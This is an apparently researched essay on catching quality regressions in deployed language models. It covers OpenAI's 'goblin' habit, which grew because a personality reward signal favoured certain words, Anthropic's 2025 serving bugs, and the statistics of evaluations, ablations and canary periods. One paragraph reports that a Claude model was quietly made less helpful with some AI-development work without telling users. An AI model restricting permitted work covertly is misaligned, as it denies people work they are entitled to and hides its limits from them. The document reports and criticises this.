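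| Measure | 7 October version | 29 October version |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, adjusted for length | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |
| Average answer length in characters | 3,361 | 2,970 |

Taken alone, some of these drops could be noise. The standard error of the new MentalHealthBench score, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is about 0.97 points, so even its three-point fall isn't overwhelming evidence. But every score fell, and so did factual accuracy. The evaluations detected the drops and the company accepted them, much as Anthropic had when it lowered Claude Code's default effort.

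OpenAI may have had good reasons, but outsiders can't judge them because the announcement gave no comparative results for the reduction in flattery, as the AI news site Mixed noted. The update also aimed to make answers both shorter and less flattering. Shortening an answer about chest pain may leave out a warning sign, whereas reducing flattery need not remove any information. Separate results for brevity and tone would have shown whether OpenAI could have reduced flattery with less loss of quality.

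### The habit that spread from one personality

Both of those regressions were large enough to show up in tests before release. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a much slower change, a gradual increase in mentions of goblins. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began to look for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the search. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Nobody was much alarmed, because the words were still rare.

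With GPT-5.4, a few months later, staff and users noticed an even bigger increase. This time OpenAI checked which users were getting the words. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, Nerdy, added a system prompt asking for a playful, enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The average Nerdy response therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the average response from the rest of ChatGPT. A breakdown by personality would have shown the habit much sooner than the overall average did. The argument for per-model evaluation also applies to settings like this one, so developers should test each version that users can select.

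The system prompt explained part of the habit, since it called for playful language. To find out why the habit was growing, OpenAI used Codex to compare the model's answers to the same tasks during reinforcement learning, some with creature words and some without. The reward signal that stood out was one OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, it gave higher scores to the answers with "goblin" or "gremlin". OpenAI had not meant to reward these words, but they were common in the kind of writing that the signal scored highly.

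OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the habit also grew without the prompt. ChatGPT's personalities can all share one set of weights, and training on Nerdy answers changes those weights. The system prompt affects how strongly a learned habit appears, but doesn't confine it to one personality. OpenAI tracked the words through training and found that mentions without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. If the rates started at 100 per million responses with the prompt and 1 per million without it, doubling would raise them to 200 and 2, and a tester who used only the default personality would hardly notice.

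Later training spread the habit. Developers reuse some of a model's own answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning. A few of the highly rated answers mention goblins, so training on them makes the model mention goblins more often, and some of those new answers enter the next set of examples. OpenAI found many examples mentioning goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It also found mentions of frogs, but most of those were legitimate.

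This loop explains why removing the source didn't fix the next model. OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, and mentions of the creatures in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. OpenAI also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never had a Nerdy option, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did without that option. Rolling back a prompt or server setting usually ends the harm, but a fault in training can survive in the data and pass to a later model.

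OpenAI's employees noticed that GPT-5.5 kept mentioning goblins as soon as they began testing it in Codex, so the company added an instruction against this to Codex's system prompt. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* recounts that users found the instruction before OpenAI had explained it. The instruction listed several creatures that the model was not to mention unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. OpenAI later published a command that starts Codex without the lines about goblins, which lets any user run a small ablation on the system prompt.

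### Slow drift across releases

OpenAI's problem with the goblins developed over several releases, and comparing each release with the previous one is poorly suited to catching such gradual changes. Suppose a company can reliably detect only drops of three points or more on some evaluation, and each release loses one point. Every release would pass, but after six of them the model would be six points worse than the version the company started from.

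In the goblin case, OpenAI saw the 175% rise, which was not a small step, but let it pass because the words were rare. Once a release with such a habit is let through, it becomes the reference for the next one. If a word appears in one answer in 10,000 and each of three releases raises its use by 175%, it ends up in about 21 answers in 10,000. Comparing each release only with the previous one doesn't show how far the model has moved from its starting point.

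The obvious remedy is to keep an older release as a fixed reference and compare every candidate with both that release and the current version. A company can also set absolute limits, such as a maximum rate of factual errors, that don't change when a new version ships. Neither replaces the comparison with the current version. The Luna update made more factual errors than the version released three weeks before it but fewer than GPT-5.6 Luna, the model from August. Someone who compared the update only with the August model would have seen an improvement and missed the recent increase in errors.

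A fixed reference also helps only with behaviour that somebody measures. No one counted mentions of goblins until a researcher happened to be annoyed by them. A developer could instead compare how often two releases use every word in the vocabulary and look at the largest differences. This would have flagged "goblin" without anyone having to think of it, but it would also have flagged many harmless words, and somebody would still have had to decide that "goblin" mattered.

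### Claude's routing error, August 2025

On 5 August 2025, Anthropic introduced a bug that sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. It had configured those servers for a forthcoming version with a context window (the most text a model can take in at once) of one million tokens, which the requests didn't need. Anthropic doesn't explain why that configuration made the answers worse, or by how much. The fault stayed roughly constant for weeks, then grew twentyfold because of a separate change.

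The error continued at a low level for 24 days. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing adjustment sent more short requests to the same servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of all Sonnet 4 requests went to those servers.

Before the adjustment, a quality score would have revealed little about the misrouting. Suppose a misrouted request is 20 percentage points more likely to fail than a correctly routed one. Misrouting 0.8% of requests would then lower the average success rate by 0.16 points, which ordinary variation between runs would hide. Misrouting 16% would lower it by 3.2 points.

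The average understates what some people experienced. Anthropic's routing is "sticky", which means follow-up requests tend to go to the server that answered the first one. A user whose request went to the wrong server was therefore likely to keep getting that server, while a colleague using the same model for the same kind of work had no trouble. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Customers who reached Claude through other companies' clouds saw much less of the problem. Misrouted traffic peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google Cloud's Vertex AI. These customers' reports of normal service were accurate too, which made the complaints look contradictory.

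A soak period would have done little to catch this bug. The bug did limited damage at first, so a soak of a day or even two weeks would have ended without raising an alarm, well before the load-balancing adjustment that made the bug serious. A canary for that adjustment had a better chance of catching it, since the share of misrouted requests would have risen in the canary group. But the people running the canary would have needed to check the quality of answers, and engineers rebalancing traffic naturally look at how busy the servers are. The adjustment was sound by itself and did harm only because of a bug that its reviewers had no reason to know about.

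Complaints spiked on 29 August, the day of the adjustment, but Anthropic didn't at first link them to such a standard change. It says it had no clear way to match complaints with recent changes. A shared log of every change, including routine ones, would have given investigators a short list of possible causes to start with. They could also have found this error without judging any answers. Each request has a known length and each server a known configuration, so a counter of short requests on long-context servers would have shown the 0.8% on the first day. Such a counter takes little work to add, but someone has to think of it before the fault occurs.

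Anthropic released a fix on 4 September. It reached the company's own platform and Vertex AI by 16 September and Bedrock two days later.

### Output corruption and a compiler fault

Anthropic's other two faults from that summer occurred on TPUs, Google's AI chips, and affected the step in which the software picks the next token. On 25 August Anthropic deployed a misconfiguration to its TPU servers, and a speed optimization then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. Some people who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer, and others got obvious syntax errors in code.

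The compiler fault goes back to December 2024. Anthropic's software selects from only the most probable tokens to avoid producing nonsense, but engineers found that the TPU version sometimes dropped the single most probable token when the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, was zero. They added a workaround and later traced the problem to a mismatch in precision. The model computes probabilities in 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the code for the chip, had converted some operations to 32-bit to save time. Two parts of the calculation could therefore rank different tokens first.

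In late August 2025 Anthropic deployed a rewrite that fixed the mismatch, and it removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary. (Its report gives both 25 and 26 August as the date.) The workaround had also been hiding a different bug. The software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens quickly. This method should have made errors only about unlikely tokens, but under certain conditions it returned completely wrong results. The correct fix therefore exposed users to an existing bug, much as the load-balancing adjustment had done. An ablation that removed only the workaround might have revealed the bug, but only if the test reproduced those conditions.

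The bug was hard to reproduce because it depended on the model's configuration, the batch size (the number of requests the chips process together), which operations ran before or after it, and even whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next. A canary group with lighter traffic than the full service might never have formed the batches that triggered the bug.

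Anthropic repaired both faults one model at a time, and each time later found the same problem in another model. In a notice that Willison quotes, Anthropic attributed 56.5 hours of worse answers from Opus 4.1, ending early on 28 August, to a rollout of the inference stack, the software that runs the models. Anthropic had by then rolled the software back for that model and had just found that Opus 4 was affected too. The dates match those of the output corruption, which continued on Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

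The compiler fault followed the same course. Anthropic first saw it on Haiku 3.5 and rolled that model back on 4 September. On 9 September its status report, *Model output quality* (2025), listed the bug as resolved, and on 12 September Anthropic added that Opus 3 had the bug too. It could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but rolled that model back as a precaution. Per-model evaluation is as useful for confirming a fix as for approving a change, so a developer who finds a serving fault on one model would do well to test every model that runs on the same software before announcing a repair.

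### Why the canaries and evaluations missed them

Anthropic already deployed changes to small canary groups first. It also ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements, and its engineers made spot checks. A canary shows only what its operators measure, and the servers kept returning answers despite these faults. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) describes an incident in which requests did fail. On 16 June 2026, requests to Claude's Sonnet and Opus models began failing at 17:23 UTC, and the failure rate reached about 10%. Anthropic posted a notice six minutes later, and the outage was over within two hours. The routing error affected a larger share of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour, but Anthropic did not release a fix until four days after that hour.

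The evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If a corrupted token causes a syntax error in a program, the agent may see the error message, correct the line and pass the final test. The evaluation then records a success, although a user would have seen the error and paid for the extra tokens. Graders that examine the transcript as well as the outcome could count such errors. Anthropic also admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

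Privacy rules slowed the investigation further. Anthropic limits when its engineers may read users' conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback, so the engineers often couldn't read the ones they needed to reproduce a bug. The company promised tools for investigating user feedback without weakening privacy, and said detailed reports from users had helped isolate the faults.

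For the output corruption, Anthropic added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process. It also replaced the approximate method for finding probable tokens with an exact one, which is slightly less efficient but removes the source of the compiler problem. It developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. Continuous evaluation is the best of these measures for catching the routing error, because a test on a separate, correctly configured server could not have detected it. It can also catch harm that appears only after a later change, which a test at release would miss.

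Users' reports remain an uncertain guide, partly because a developer may have made the answers worse on purpose. In September 2025 Anthropic said that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. However, it deliberately made Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, less helpful with some work on developing AI models, and did not tell the people affected. According to Mint's *Anthropic apologises for hidden safeguards in Mythos-based Fable 5 model*, the company apologised after researchers found out, and promised to make such restrictions visible. A user who met the hidden restriction could easily have reported it as a bug. With visible restrictions, engineers would not have to look for a bug that does not exist, and users would have better reason to suspect a fault when an answer gets worse without a notice.

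OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, may make accounts of training faults more regular. The company released it with six reports on unexpected or concerning model behaviour it had seen over the previous six months.

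## How large a test, an ablation and a soak period must be

Anthropic has not said how many tasks it used to measure the 3% drop that led it to withdraw its length limits, but outsiders can calculate how many would have been enough. They can use similar arithmetic to work out which ablations can find a harmful line in a prompt and how many sessions a canary needs. The pass rates, prompt lines and session counts in the worked cases below are hypothetical.

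### The error in a pass rate

An agent that passes 80% of the tasks in an evaluation would score slightly differently on another set of equally hard tasks, or on a second run of the same tasks. The standard error is the typical size of this chance variation. For a pass rate p on n independent tasks, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), so a pass rate of 80% on 500 tasks has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. In about 95% of such tests, the measured rate is within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate, which is 3.5 points in this example.

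If each version is tested on a separate set of tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. If the old version scores 80% and the new one 77%, on 500 tasks each, that standard error is 2.6 points, nearly as large as the 3-point drop.

Before running the test, the developer has to choose how often to accept each kind of mistake. The significance level is the chance of raising an alarm over a harmless change, and 5% is the usual choice. (A two-sided test divides that 5% between apparent losses and apparent gains.) Power is the chance of raising an alarm when the change has caused a loss of a stated size. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that turns these choices into a number of tasks. For a 5% level and 80% power it is

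n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / d²

where d is the loss to detect, written as a fraction, and v is the variance of the difference for a single task. With different tasks for each version, v is 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23 = 0.337, so detecting a fall from 80% to 77% takes about 2,940 tasks per version. With 500 per version, the developer would detect it about one time in five.

Because the formula squares d, detecting a small loss takes a very large number of tasks. A fall of 1.5 points needs about 11,500 per version. A result of "no significant regression" from a small test is therefore only weak evidence that there was none. If both versions scored 80% on 500 tasks each, a true fall of almost 5 points would still be consistent with the data. A developer could instead release a change only if the test rules out a loss of 3 points or more. This takes a similar number of tasks, but a test that is too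 small then blocks the release instead of letting it through.

### Running both versions on the same tasks

Many tasks are too easy or too hard to show a difference between the two versions. If the developer runs both versions on the same tasks, it can look only at the flips, meaning the tasks that one version passes and the other fails. After a harmless change, flips for the worse and for the better should be equally likely. The statistician McNemar published a test based on this idea in 1947, and Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) adapted it to language models in *When LLMs get significantly worse*.

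If 10% of results flip when the pass rate falls from 80% to 77%, then 6.5% of tasks go from pass to fail and 3.5% go from fail to pass. The variance v shrinks to 0.10 − 0.03² = 0.099, and the formula gives about 860 tasks instead of 2,940. In a typical test of that size, 56 tasks get worse and 30 get better. A fair coin tossed 86 times would give a split that uneven less than 1% of the time.

The 10% figure is within the range that Kübler's team at Amazon measured for some variants of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Changes that should have made no difference, such as repeating the run or using other chips, flipped 1.3% to 2.8% of results. In the two variants that had clearly lost accuracy, 9% and 13% flipped. But another variant flipped 8.7% of its results without losing accuracy, so measuring harm requires the direction of the flips as well as their number.

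Agents' results probably flip more often, since agents take many steps and an early difference can change the later ones. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran each of their coding agents ten times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that ask an agent to fix real problems in Python projects. With identical settings, the agent built on the model Devstral-2 solved between 61.8% and 65.0% of the tasks, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. If results vary independently across tasks, about 12% of them would flip between two runs of the same agent. For agents with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, about 22% would flip, and finding a 3-point loss would take nearly 2,000 tasks.

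Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found a rule of thumb that falls between these figures. On many evaluations, the variance of the difference between two models of similar strength is about p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. At a pass rate of 80%, roughly 16% of tasks flip, and finding the same loss takes about 1,390 tasks. The figure of 860 therefore applies to a stable system and a small change, and a developer should measure the flip rate before relying on it. Running the old version twice is enough for a first estimate.

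### More tasks or more runs

A score depends partly on which tasks the evaluation happens to include and partly on chance between runs, since the system may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Repeating each task and averaging the results reduces only the variation between runs. In an example from Miller, where the system's chance of passing a task is spread evenly from 0 to 100%, variation between runs accounts for two thirds of the score's variance when each task is run once. Running each task twice cuts the total variance by a third and running it four times cuts it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

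Wang's measurements suggest that repeating tasks is usually worthwhile, because in paired comparisons the variation between runs was typically larger than the variation between tasks. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark of 164 problems, two typical models must differ by about 11 points for a significant result if the analyst runs each problem once and ignores the pairing. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging repeated runs reduces it to between 2 and 4. If the number of runs is fixed and there are plenty of tasks, new tasks are at least as good as repeats. Repeats are useful when, as is common, writing another good task costs more than rerunning an old one.

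Randomness between runs also raises Miller's best-known figure, the roughly 969 questions he calculates are needed to detect a 3-point difference. He recommends that new evaluations contain at least 1,000. His figure uses a variance of 1/9, but his stated assumptions (scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, with a correlation of 0.5 between the models) give 1/12, which reduces the number to about 730. He also assumes no variation between runs, because an analyst can sometimes read the probability of the right answer directly from the model. Nobody can do that for an agent that works through dozens of steps. With one sampled answer per question, his other assumptions give about 3,600 questions.

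It is less clear whether a regression test should count the variation between tasks at all. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a power analysis, from a study matching Bjarnason's, in which detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs of the 500 tasks and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36. On the same reasoning, detecting a 3-point loss takes only 4 runs of each version. This calculation treats the 500 tasks as the only ones that matter, which Wang calls inappropriate for most evaluations because the questions stand in for a broader ability. I think it is legitimate for a developer who wants to know whether a new line changed the agent's behaviour, since a real loss on a fixed set of tasks still counts. But the developer can't use it to estimate how large the loss will be on customers' work.

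Miller gives reasons against setting the temperature to zero to remove variation between runs, as do Bjarnason and colleagues. Bjarnason's team still found standard deviations above 1.5 points for some agents at zero, because the serving software is not fully deterministic. The setting also changed what they were measuring, with one agent's success rate falling from 31.4% to 20.4%, so a developer who tests at zero and serves at another temperature has tested a different product. Test hardware also adds noise, as a later section describes.

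### Related tasks and small evaluations

The formulas so far assume independent tasks. Evaluations often break this assumption by including several questions about one document, or many bugs from one codebase. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect on school mathematics problems made from templates by changing the names and numbers. Scores on 100 problems from 100 templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With ten problems from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The usual 95% interval hardly changed in width, so in the second case it contained the true score only 51% of the time.

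Survey statisticians handle this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tasks from each source and ρ is the correlation between tasks that share a source. Dividing the number of tasks by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent tasks. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 for the templates, so 100 problems from ten templates are equivalent to about 13 independent ones. On SWE-bench Verified, where the sources are code repositories, ρ was only 0.037, but 40 tasks from two repositories were still equivalent to about 26 drawn at random.

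For a paired test, the relevant correlation is between different tasks' changes in result. For example, a line about running tests might worsen results on every project that uses a certain testing tool and on no others. If the 860 tasks came in groups of five, with a correlation of 0.2 within each group, the developer would need about 1,550 tasks.

The usual confidence interval also relies on a normal approximation that works poorly for small evaluations. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of evaluations with known true scores. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained the true score 92.5% of the time, and it did worse with fewer questions. If an agent passes all 20 tasks in a suite, the formula gives a standard error of zero. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives Bowyer's team recommends, runs from about 84%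 to 100%, so a developer who sees 20 out of 20 before and after a change has learned little about whether the change affected performance.

Some tasks cost money to run but don't help the comparison. Kübler and colleagues ran the unmodified model ten times on a benchmark of 12,032 questions, and the result never changed on 5,604 of them. Leaving those out nearly halved the benchmark but kept 86% and 89% of the results that flipped in two degraded variants. This works well for small numerical changes to a model, which mostly affect borderline questions. I'd be wary of doing it for prompt changes, because a new instruction can break a task the agent had always passed, and the test wouldn't catch that if the task had been removed.

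### The cost of breadth

Running more evaluations makes developers more likely to detect a harmful change, but also more likely to flag a harmless one. Twenty evaluations on three models make 60 comparisons. At a 5% level, a harmless change produces about three false alarms on average (60 × 0.05), and if the comparisons are independent, there is a 95% chance of at least one. Around half of these false alarms will look like improvements if the tests are two-sided, but all of them will look like losses if the developer tests only for losses at the 5% level.

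The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. Each of the 60 comparisons is then tested at the 0.083% level, which keeps the chance of any false alarm from a harmless change below 5%. This raises the 1.96 in the sample-size formula to 3.34, so the paired test needs about 1,930 tasks per evaluation instead of 860. If the developer still uses 860, the power to detect a 3-point loss on any one evaluation falls from 80% to about 30%.

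The whole programme then takes about 231,000 runs, counting both versions. *AgentAssay* (2026), which proposes a regression testing method for agents, estimates that one trial costs between $0.01 and $1.00. Testing a single prompt change would therefore cost between $2,300 and $231,000, and a company that edits its prompt weekly would pay that amount each week.

A less strict correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it flags. The analyst sorts the 60 p-values (a p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the change is harmless) and compares the smallest with 5%/60, the next with twice that, the third with three times that, and so on. The analyst then flags every result up to the last one below its limit. This procedure will usually find more of the affected evaluations than Bonferroni if a change has worsened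 results on ten of them, but it has little advantage if only one is affected.

Developers can also test in two stages, first running all 60 comparisons at the usual 5% level, then repeating the three or so that raise an alarm on fresh tasks. The second stage adds only about 5% more runs. A harmless change will raise a false alarm on the same comparison twice, in the same direction, less than 8% of the time. However, requiring two alarms reduces power. If each stage has an 80% chance of detecting a real 3-point loss, both will detect it only 64% of the time. Doubling the number of tasks in the second stage recovers most of the lost power and adds few runs, because only a few comparisons are repeated.

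Kübler and colleagues combine all the evaluations into one decision per model, rather than testing each separately, and compare three ways of doing so. The pooled test combines the flips from all the evaluations. The max-drop test takes the evaluation with the most striking loss and calculates how often chance alone would produce a loss as striking in at least one evaluation. Fisher's method combines the p-values of all the evaluations, and its sensitivity falls between that of the other two.

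Which test works better depends on whether a change affects every evaluation or only one. For example, a team might run 20 evaluations of 500 tasks each, with 10% of tasks flipping between pass and fail. If a change lowers every score by one point, a test on a single evaluation has a 10% chance of detecting it, while the pooled test has a chance of almost 90%. But if the change lowers one score by 3 points and leaves the rest unchanged, the average falls by 0.15 points, and the pooled test will nearly always miss it. The effect of Anthropic's length limits showed up on one evaluation in a broader set, and the max-drop test is suited to that pattern.

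Kübler's team suggests running all three tests and raising an alarm if any p-value is below 5%, which keeps the false alarm rate under 15%. One of their compressed models had lost only 0.11 points overall, and the pooled test gave a p-value of 0.21, but the other two tests both gave about 0.013. That could be real damage confined to one benchmark, or one of the false alarms that the rule allows. Pooling across models as well would defeat the purpose of per-model evaluation, so evaluating each model separately unavoidably requires more comparisons.

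### Which versions an ablation needs

Suppose a release added k lines to the prompt, and an evaluation of the whole release found a drop in performance. The developer can remove one line at a time from the full prompt or add one line at a time to the old prompt. Either method requires testing k + 1 versions. A full factorial design, which tests every combination of lines, requires 2ᵏ. For ten lines, that is 11 versions with either of the first two methods and 1,024 with the factorial design.

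The short methods can fail completely when lines interact. In this case two lines are harmful only together:

| Pass rate (%) | Without line B | With line B |
|---|---|---|
| Without line A | 80 | 80 |
| With line A | 80 | 77 |

Adding either line alone to the old prompt doesn't change the score, but adding both lowers it by 3 points. A developer who tests each addition separately would therefore approve both and release the worse prompt. OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-4o, where each change had looked beneficial alone. Removing one line at a time from the full prompt reveals the problem in this case, because deleting either line restores the score to 80%.

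Two redundant lines have the opposite pattern. Imagine that line A tells the agent to be concise and line B tells it to keep its messages short. Either is enough to suppress some useful reasoning, and the other then does no further damage:

| Pass rate (%) | Without line B | With line B |
|---|---|---|
| Without line A | 80 | 77 |
| With line A | 77 | 77 |

If two lines in a prompt each cause the same harm, adding either one alone reveals it, but removing either one alone does not, because the other still causes it. A developer who ablates the full prompt line by line would therefore conclude that both lines are harmless. Similarly, if two lines give the same useful warning, each looks unnecessary while the other is present, and a developer who deletes both on that evidence loses the benefit. The safe procedure is to delete one line, then test the remaining lines again in the shorter prompt.

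The interaction is the score with both lines, minus the scores with each alone, plus the score with neither. It is −3 in the first table and +3 in the second. Estimating it takes many more runs than comparing two versions because it combines four noisy scores. If variation between runs causes most of the flips, a 3-point interaction needs about 1,740 tasks on each of the four versions, or about 7,000 runs in total, compared with about 1,700 for a 3-point difference between two versions.

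In both tables, however, comparing the old prompt with the complete new one reveals the whole 3-point loss and needs only two versions, so it makes sense to run that comparison first and then use ablation to find the cause. Some developers search by halves, testing half of the new lines and then narrowing down. This is quick when a single line causes the loss, but if two lines do harm only together and fall into different halves, both halves pass.

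A factorial design with ten lines has 1,024 possible versions, but the developer doesn't need a full evaluation of each one. For every run, a program can include or leave out each line at random, and the analyst then compares all the runs that had a given line with all those that lacked it. With 11,000 runs, each on a different task, the standard error of each line's effect is about 0.8 points. It would be 1.8 points if the same runs were split among 11 versions, the full prompt and ten that each lack one line. However, the factorial design estimates each line's average effect across prompts with and without the other lines. In the first table, line A's average effect is −1.5 points, but its effect in the prompt that customers would get is −3.

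Fractional factorial designs test a chosen subset of the combinations. With three lines, a developer might test four of the eight versions: A alone, B alone, C alone, and all three together. Each line appears in two versions and is missing from two. Suppose A has no effect, and B and C are harmful only in combination. The three versions with one line score 80%, and the version with all three scores 77%. Versions with A average 78.5% and versions without it average 80%, so A appears to lower the score by 1.5 points, as do B and C. This design can't separate the effect of each line from the interaction of the other two, a problem statisticians call aliasing. Testing the other four versions as well would show that A has no effect.

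Testing a larger fraction of the possible versions leaves fewer effects mixed together. For ten lines, a well-chosen set of 32 versions can separate the effect of each line from the interactions between pairs of lines, and a well-chosen set of 128 can also separate those interactions from each other. Both designs assume that interactions among three or more lines are negligible. This assumption is often reasonable in a factory but less certain for sentences that a model reads together.

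Another compromise is the Shapley value from game theory, which is a line's average effect over every order in which the lines could be added. With two lines, A's value is the average of its effect when it is added to the old prompt and its effect when it is added after B. The values always add up to the total change, which avoids the double counting that happens when separate deletions each recover the same 3 points. Ten lines have more than 3.6 million orders, so analysts sample some of them. Fifty random orders would require testing up to 362 versions of the prompt.

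Shapley values divide responsibility among the lines, but they don't predict what a deletion will do. Each line has a value of −1.5 in both tables above, but deleting line A from the full prompt recovers 3 points in the first case and nothing in the second. For a team deciding whether to delete a sentence, I would rather have the four scores than the two Shapley values.

Long prompts also bring back the problem of many comparisons. If 40 lines have no effect, removing each in turn and testing at the 5% level produces two false alarms on average. All 40 comparisons share the same run of the full prompt, so if that run scored low by chance, nearly every deletion will seem to help. A standard rule when comparing k versions with a shared one is to give the shared version about √k times as many runs as each of the others, or roughly six times as many for 40 lines.

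### How many sessions a soak period needs

An evaluation measures a rate on chosen tasks. A soak period also has to expose faults that nobody thought to test for, so it must at least include enough sessions for such a fault to occur once. If a fault affects a fraction p of sessions, the chance that it appears in none of n independent sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p), which is about 3/p for small p because ln(0.05) ≈ −3 and ln(1 − p) ≈ −p. A fault that affects one session in 1,000 therefore needs about 3,000 sessions for a 95% chance of occurring at least once, and about 4,600 for a 99% chance.

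By the same rule, a developer who sees no faults in 3,000 sessions can say with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below about one in 1,000. A product with a million sessions a day could still have up to 1,000 faults a day.

A fault has to be noticed as well as occur, and this usually increases the number of sessions needed far more than the fault's rarity does. Suppose that 5% of sessions meet the condition that triggers a bug, that one in five of those goes visibly wrong, and that one in 100 of the affected users reports it. Reports then arrive at a rate of 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.01, or one in 10,000 sessions. By the 3/p rule, the test needs 30,000 sessions. If the product has 200,000 sessions a day, that takes 15 days when the canary gets 1% of them and a day and a half when it gets 10%.

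Even then, the developer may not recognise the report. If users complain about something else once in every 1,000 sessions, those 30,000 sessions will produce about 30 unrelated complaints, give or take five or six, and the bug will add three. Even with a control group large enough to measure the normal rate exactly, the canary would need about 800,000 sessions to detect an increase that small with 80% power, which would take more than a year at 2,000 sessions a day.

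Improving the measurement saves much more time than enlarging the canary. If an automatic counter can detect the trigger's effect in every affected session, as a count of cache misses might have done for Claude Code's stale sessions, p is 5% and the rule requires 60 sessions, which the canary gets in less than an hour.

These figures assume that sessions are independent. A thousand sessions from 50 heavy users contain less information than a thousand from different people, because each user brings the same projects and habits to every session. The design effect applies here too, with users as the sources.

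### Looking at the results every day

A responsible team checks a canary's dashboard every day. But if the team applies an ordinary 5% test at each check and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm rises above 5%. It is about 14% with five evenly spaced checks, about 19% with ten and about 25% with 20. With unlimited checks, a false alarm is certain eventually. A developer who keeps adding tasks to an evaluation until the difference becomes significant raises the chance of a false alarm in the same way.

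Medical trials have the same problem, so statisticians plan the looks in advance and use a stricter threshold than the usual 5% at each one. Pocock's method uses the same threshold every time. For five looks it is about 1.6%, and the trial needs up to 23% more data than one with a single look. The O'Brien–Fleming method starts with an extremely strict threshold and ends close to 5%, so it needs only about 3% more data. A test that uses it stops early only for drastic harm, which suits a small canary. A company that is about to expose many more people may prefer Pocock's thresholds, which make the test more likely to stop early for moderate harm.

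Sequential tests allow a decision after every observation. AgentAssay adapts the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, to agents. Suppose the old version's pass rate is known to be 80%, and the developer wants to detect a fall to 77%. The test keeps a running ratio of how likely the results are at a 77% pass rate to how likely they are at 80%. The ratio starts at 1, and each pass multiplies it by 0.77/0.80 and each failure by 0.23/0.20. The developer stops and declares a regression if the ratio reaches 16, or stops and accepts the change if it falls to 0.21. These limits give roughly a 5% chance of a false alarm and 80% power. On average the test takes about 510 tasks if the change is harmless and 700 if the pass rate has fallen to 77%, against 1,140 for an equivalent fixed-size test. Any single test can take much longer than the average, so developers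 usually set a maximum.

Another kind of sequential test works by betting. The developer starts with an imaginary balance of 1 and bets repeatedly that the change is harmful, at odds that would be fair if it were harmless. In a fair game, the chance of the balance ever reaching 20 is at most one in 20. The developer can therefore check after every result, stop at any time, and declare a regression if the balance has reached 20, with a false alarm rate of at most 5%. For example, the developer could bet 30% of the current balance that the next flip will be for the worse. In the 80% to 77% case, where 65% of flips are for the worse, the balance reaches 20 after roughly 70 flips on average, or about 700 tasks.

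Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, use betting to reduce the number of answers that people must label to correct a model grader. Their method starts from the grader's scores. People then label one prompt at a time until the method can classify an update as better, worse or within a chosen tolerance. The third result is useful for releases because it gives a developer positive evidence that a change did little harm.

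The method also has to decide which prompts people should check. Zhou's team shows that choosing the ones where the grader is unsure can work badly, because a single confident mistake on a rarely checked prompt would have an enormous effect on the estimate. The test must keep its bets small to allow for such a mistake, even if none occurs. In the team's experiments, the usual way of choosing prompts needed more labels as the grader's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%. The team's own design checks more of the confident scores and needed fewer labels than any alternative.

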